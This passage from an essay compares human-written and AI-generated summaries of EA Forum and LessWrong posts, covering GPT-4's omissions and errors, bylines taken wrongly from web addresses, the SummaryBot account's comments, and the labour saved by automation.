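Some posts were too long for GPT-4 to accept in one message, so McDoodles cut text from the middle until the rest fitted. The individual summaries did not show where this had happened. It may explain why the entry on one of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI roundups, which tend to be very long, consists of three vague sentences about regulation, a debate over GPT-4 and the AI efforts of Amazon and Apple.

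McDoodles and Siao had done little checking and considered the summaries "good enough to be useful", but warned that GPT-4 often left out useful details or got the emphasis wrong. They had not noticed it making anything up, though they added in the LessWrong version that this was possible.

Readers could spot some errors without opening the original posts. The summary of a post about dangerous fungi includes the claim that fungi are the only species known to have driven another species to extinction. Fungi are not a single species, and humans have driven many species to extinction. The mistake could have come from the post or from GPT-4, but a human editor would probably have noticed it.

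Readers mostly complained about smaller things. Several bylines were wrong because the scripts took authors' names from web addresses, and posts with several authors were credited to one. McDoodles found the cause and promised a fix for the next issue. One commenter found the summaries dry and not very enjoyable. McDoodles agreed and suggested shorter entries, bullet points or "little poems" to introduce the sections.

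The same commenter wanted the posts sorted by topic, because the page was divided only into an EA Forum half and a LessWrong half. Williams had stopped dividing the summaries by forum seven months earlier, in *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)*. McDoodles planned to group posts by their tags, but the commenter had already pointed out that people add tags by hand and inconsistently. Williams could read a post and decide where it belonged.

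It is unclear whether the project continued. The archive lists only one issue by McDoodles and Siao, but it depends on tags too and omits one of Williams's own issues, so it could also be missing a second one of theirs.

### SummaryBot

In 2023 the EA Forum's team began posting machine-written summaries as comments under individual posts, from an account called SummaryBot. Each comment has a short "executive summary" followed by a list of key points. Williams had also posted some summaries under the original posts, but had gathered them into a weekly issue as well, which SummaryBot does not do.

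Readers therefore have to find a post before they see its summary, so the summaries help them decide whether to read on but not keep up with new posts. But SummaryBot covers posts that Williams would probably never have reached. One of its early summaries on the EA Forum covers a report on a stall at a student fair in Uppsala, where 62 people played a three-minute game to decide which charity would get a dollar. The team does not explain on the account's page how it chooses posts.

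The account was still active in 2026, when one of its summaries covered a post on how much funders should pay to reduce existential risk. The summary gives the author's two tentative limits, about $5.4 million and roughly $3 billion for each 0.01% of risk removed, and briefly explains where each came from. It is more informative than most of the GPT-4 entries of 2023, although only someone who had read the post could tell whether the emphasis was right. The EA Forum Team ends each comment by inviting readers to reply if they find a problem.

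Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of Williams's summaries or of either machine version. Williams's summaries also contained the wrong emphasis that McDoodles warned about, most clearly in the summary of the climate report. Williams attached doubts to particular summaries, such as those of the GiveWell critique and Hubinger's post on deceptive alignment, so readers knew where to be careful, whereas McDoodles and Siao gave one general warning for all 32 entries and SummaryBot adds the same closing line under every post.

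Automation clearly took less labour. Williams read or skimmed every eligible post each week, and Snell then spent additional time turning some of the summaries into audio. McDoodles needed a day and about $5, mostly for setup.

The EA Forum's team reasoned similarly about its podcasts. A team member explained in the comments on the podcast announcement that AI could narrate every forum post for the price of having professionals read a few posts a week. Some listeners still preferred a human voice, and one argued that volunteers would gladly record posts for free. Baker and Reinstein had done that, but their readings stopped after about six months.
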